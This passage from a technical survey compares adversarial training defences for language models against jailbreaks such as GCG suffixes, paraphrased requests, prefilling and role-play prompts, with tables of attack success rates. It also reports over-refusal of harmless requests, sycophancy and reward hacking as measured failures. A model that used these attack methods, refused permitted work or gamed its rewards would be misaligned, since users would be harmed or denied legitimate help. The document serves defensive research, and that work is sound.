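CAT greatly reduces the success of suffixes found by search on all three models, but rewritten requests still work 40% of the time on Phi-3-mini and 77.5% on Mistral-7B. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The paper reports complete robustness for Phi-3-mini after CAPO, but its appendix includes an attack that fills the prompt with examples and succeeded 17.5% of the time.

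The gain depends on the shifts. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO's loss but no shifts, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. It fell by 52.5 points with the ten-step search and by 62.5 points with a one-step search, though the one-step version lost slightly more accuracy on knowledge tests. A single step may therefore be enough, as with BERT.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resist continuous shifts and how well they resist GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models, so the relationship needs more testing. An attack with no limit on how far it can shift the embeddings still breaks every model they trained.

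### How much computation does it save?

The natural comparison is with R2D2, an earlier form of full adversarial training that searches for GCG suffixes during training. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to compute one adversarial example, while CAT needs 20. A whole training run takes about 166 million passes with R2D2, 553,000 with CAPO and 234,000 with CAT, so CAT uses about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. Part of this gap comes from shorter training, since CAT processes about 50,000 examples and R2D2 about 512,000. Averaged over the examples processed, CAT uses about 70 times fewer passes.

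The reduction in GPU-hours is even smaller. *MixAT* (2025) reports that CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100 GPUs for Zephyr-7B, or about 13 GPU-hours, while R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. CAT therefore used about a tenth of the GPU-hours. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

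Pass counts probably overstate the saving, because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less compute than backward passes, and a GPU can process many candidate suffixes at once. R2D2 also doesn't renew its attacks at every training step.

### What do the models lose?

R2D2 makes models sensitive to the style of a request. The harmful requests in its training data are mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 refuses "Tell me a story" but complies when asked politely. It also refused some harmful commands but complied when the same requests were phrased politely. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, while Zephyr-7B trained with CAT answered nearly all of them.

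Other tests show a narrower gap. On 5,700 multiple-choice questions in chat format, ordinary Zephyr-7B refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308. On MT-Bench, which rates the quality of open-ended answers out of 10, ordinary Zephyr-7B scored 7.28, the CAT version 5.51 and the R2D2 version 5.74.

Standard knowledge tests can miss such losses because they often skip the chat format, in which refusals appear. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) measured usefulness by how often a model's answers beat those of an older reference model. After CAT, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, while the GCG attack's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%, but GCG still succeeded 20.6% of the time.

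Fu and Wang also ask why training on shifted embeddings should help against changes to the input itself. They analyse a simplified linear transformer that sees $N$ worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker may change $M$ of the examples by up to $\rho$ each. After training with radius $\varepsilon$, the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

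$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4} + \text{a constant}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ describe how much the embedding matrix stretches its input in different directions. A larger training radius lowers this limit. However, an upper limit can fall without the actual error falling, and the attack in this model adds bounded real-valued changes to numbers. Tokens appear only by analogy, so the result doesn't close the gap between small shifts and replaced words.

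Based on the formula, Fu and Wang try to keep the singular values similar by adding their variance to CAT's loss. On Vicuna-7B, their method, ER-CAT, raised the win rate from 36.7% with CAT to 65.1%, but GCG's success rate also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. ER-CAT weights the safety terms at 0.1, while CAT weights them at 0.5, and this lower weight alone could explain the better answers on Vicuna-7B. Changing the weight of the variance term from 0.2 to 1.0 made little consistent difference.

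WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the search but gives difficult examples more weight, in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is the example's loss. With $\tau = 1$, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get 12% and 88% of the weight, and with $\tau = 10$ they get 45% and 55%. The version that recomputes $\tau$ at each step lowered the average success of four attack types against Mistral-7B with CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%. The model still answered 95% of the harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B it lowered attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

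### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the vectors inside the network instead of the input embeddings. Write the model as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ contains the layers up to the point of the shift and $g$ the rest. In the targeted version by Sheshadri and colleagues, the search and the training are

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\hat y\big), \qquad \min_\theta L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),y\big)$$

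They apply the shifts inside the network because hidden layers represent more abstract features, so a small shift there may correspond to a larger change in meaning. They shift four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's positions.

To preserve the model's usefulness, training either includes ordinary conversations or penalises the KL divergence between the original and trained models on harmless prompts. The KL penalty generally worked better, and it resembles SMART's proximal term.

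The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs. Refusal training uses the towards and away terms without shifts. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the beginning of the answer.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| Shifted embeddings and hidden layers | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

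Refusal training alone gives most of the improvement under prefilling and GCG, but it makes PAIR more successful. The last row combines two kinds of shift, so it doesn't show how much the hidden layers add. Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

An untargeted search, which only tries to make the safe answer less likely, did about as well as a targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. Aiming the search at the harmful answer therefore helps, much as TAT's choice of a wrong label helped with BERT.

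### Combining paraphrases with continuous shifts

MixAT starts from the weakness of CAT against rewritten prompts. It first paraphrases the harmful request, then searches for a continuous shift around the paraphrase. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, the search covers

$$\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

On average, half of the training batches use paraphrases and the other half use the plain requests, and every batch includes a continuous shift. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains separately on paraphrases and on shifted plain requests.

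*MixAT* counts a request as defended only if the model resists every attack tried. In the table, "any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded, and "answered" is the share of 250 harmless requests, designed to reveal over-refusal, that the model answered. All values are percentages.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, any attack | Zephyr-7B, answered | Llama-3-8B, any attack | Llama-3-8B, answered |
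| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 98.8 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 67.5 | 50.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT with KL term | 97.5 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| DualAT | 22.5 | 47.2 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with searched suffixes | 7.5 | 56.4 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

Most of the gain comes from using both kinds of change. On Zephyr-7B, using only paraphrases or only shifts leaves at least two thirds of the requests open to some attack, while DualAT leaves 22.5%. Applying the shift on top of the paraphrase protects only three more requests out of 40, but it makes the model answer harmless ones much more often. The LAT figures are less certain, because the Llama-3-8B model released by LAT's developers did better, at 40.0%, than the retrained one in the table.

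The paraphrases have to be generated against the current model as it trains. Generating all the attacks in advance, against the model before adversarial training, roughly doubled the share of requests open to attack on both models. On Zephyr-7B, a MixAT run costs an estimated $11, compared with $20 for CAT. MixAT is cheaper only because it takes 300 training steps instead of 760, as each step takes about 50% longer. Including GCG suffixes in a tenth of the examples raises the cost about eightfold and halves the share of requests still open to attack on that model.

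Larger models show the same trade-off. On Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT reduced the share of requests open to attack from 100% to 7.5%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 98.8% to 47.2%. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, falling from 81.1% to 80.7%.

### Consistency training

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to behave on an altered prompt $x'$ as it does on the plain prompt $x$. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, the altered prompt adds a preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For jailbreaks, it adds text such as a role-play scenario to a harmful request.

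They test two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), introduced by Chua and colleagues in 2024, samples an answer to the plain prompt from the initial model $\pi_0$. It then trains the model $\pi_\theta$ to give that answer to the altered prompt. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big) + \text{a constant}$$

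BCT's loss is VAT's penalty with a real altered prompt in place of $x+\delta$. Both methods hold the output for the plain input fixed during each update, but BCT takes that output from the initial model and never recomputes it, so the model can't lower the loss by giving the same empty answer to every prompt.

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the network's internal vectors instead of its answers. With $h_{t,l}$ the vector at token position $t$ and layer $l$, the loss is the average over positions and layers of

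$$\big\lVert h^{\theta}_{t,l}(x') - h^{\text{initial}}_{t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions led to erratic behaviour. In a preliminary experiment, Irpan and colleagues replaced the internal vectors for the altered prompt with those for the plain one, and Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophantic answers 86% of the time, up from 49%. This suggested that training the model to make the vectors match might work.

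The table shows percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks. MMLU accuracy comes from the sycophancy runs. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, and the last column covers harmless requests that look harmful. DPO trains the model to prefer its answer to the plain prompt over its answer to the altered one. "Older answers" means ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an earlier model.

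| Training | Avoids sycophancy | MMLU | ClearHarm attack success | WildguardTest attack success | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 47.2 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 24.0 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 63.8 |
| Older answers | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 87.5 |

BCT nearly eliminates successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but it also makes the model refuse a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals. ACT reduces usefulness only a little, but it protects much less than BCT. The gains on sycophancy are larger for models that start worse. Gemma 3 27B avoided sycophancy 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its MMLU accuracy rose slightly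 with both methods.

These tests used jailbreak prompts fixed in advance, some of them of types used in training, and did not search for new prompts against the trained models. The 2.9% is therefore not comparable with GCG's success rate against CAT, and an attacker who adapts to the model could do better.

Consistency training, like VAT, can also stabilise wrong answers. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in altered form. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

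### Which methods need altered prompts?

CAT and LAT need someone to supply safe and harmful answers but don't need altered prompts, whereas consistency training needs altered prompts and takes its answers from the model itself.

| Method | What the search shifts | Altered prompts | Supplied answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAT | embeddings | no | no |
| CAT, CAPO | embeddings | no | safe and harmful |
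| Targeted LAT | hidden layers | no | safe and harmful |
| MixAT | embeddings | paraphrases | safe and harmful |
| BCT, ACT | nothing | yes | no |

None of the LLM methods in the table keeps both of VAT's savings. A label-free search around a harmful request would find the shift that most changes the model's answer, but that change could just as well be from one refusal to another. Supplying the harmful answer directs the search towards shifts that make the model comply, and a well-chosen altered prompt does the same.

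### Which training transfers between attacks?

Some language models score texts instead of writing them. Retrievers and rerankers score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and reward models score answers during the training of LLMs. Failure is easy to define for these models, since they fail when they score an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer above a good one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses this definition to test whether training against one type of attack helps against others.

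Their embedding-space method is PGD with a single ascent step and the correct ranking as its label. They compared it with training on simple character and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps, inserted text and paraphrases. The combined method uses all of these except paraphrases.

Given up to 512 edits, the editing attacks succeed most of the time against almost every model, so the average number of edits needed is more informative than the success rate. The average counts each failed attack as 512 edits. The first four columns of numbers are for reward models, and the last is for rerankers. A sentence-insertion attack succeeds if it raises a good text's score.

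| Training | Edits needed, simple edits | Edits needed, gradient-guided swaps | Edits needed, contextual swaps | Inserted sentence, success, reward models | Inserted sentence, success, rerankers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% | 21.1% |
| PGD | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% | 20.1% |
| Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% | 21.8% |
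| Inserted text | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23% | 21.1% |
| Combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% | 0.32% |

PGD training increases the number of edits that all three editing attacks need, but training on actual edits increases it more. PGD barely changes how often attacks that insert sentences succeed, which small shifts of existing embeddings don't cover. Training on inserted text nearly eliminates that weakness. It also protects reward models against editing attacks slightly better than PGD does, but it makes rerankers slightly easier to attack with edits. Training on paraphrases adds little robustness.

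PGD is still a good regulariser. It gave the lowest loss on unaltered data for both retrievers and rerankers, and raised average task performance from 57.0 to 58.1 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.2 for rerankers.

Robust reward models can also improve the LLMs trained with them. During this training, an LLM may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had undergone the combined training at medium strength. A judge model preferred the second copy's answers in 46.1% of comparisons and the first's in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a looser limit on how far the LLM could move from its starting point, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The experiment doesn't show how much PGD contributed to the improvement.

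Having several models vote on each judgement is an alternative that needs no retraining. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B judging alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models, though each judgement then requires running all seven.
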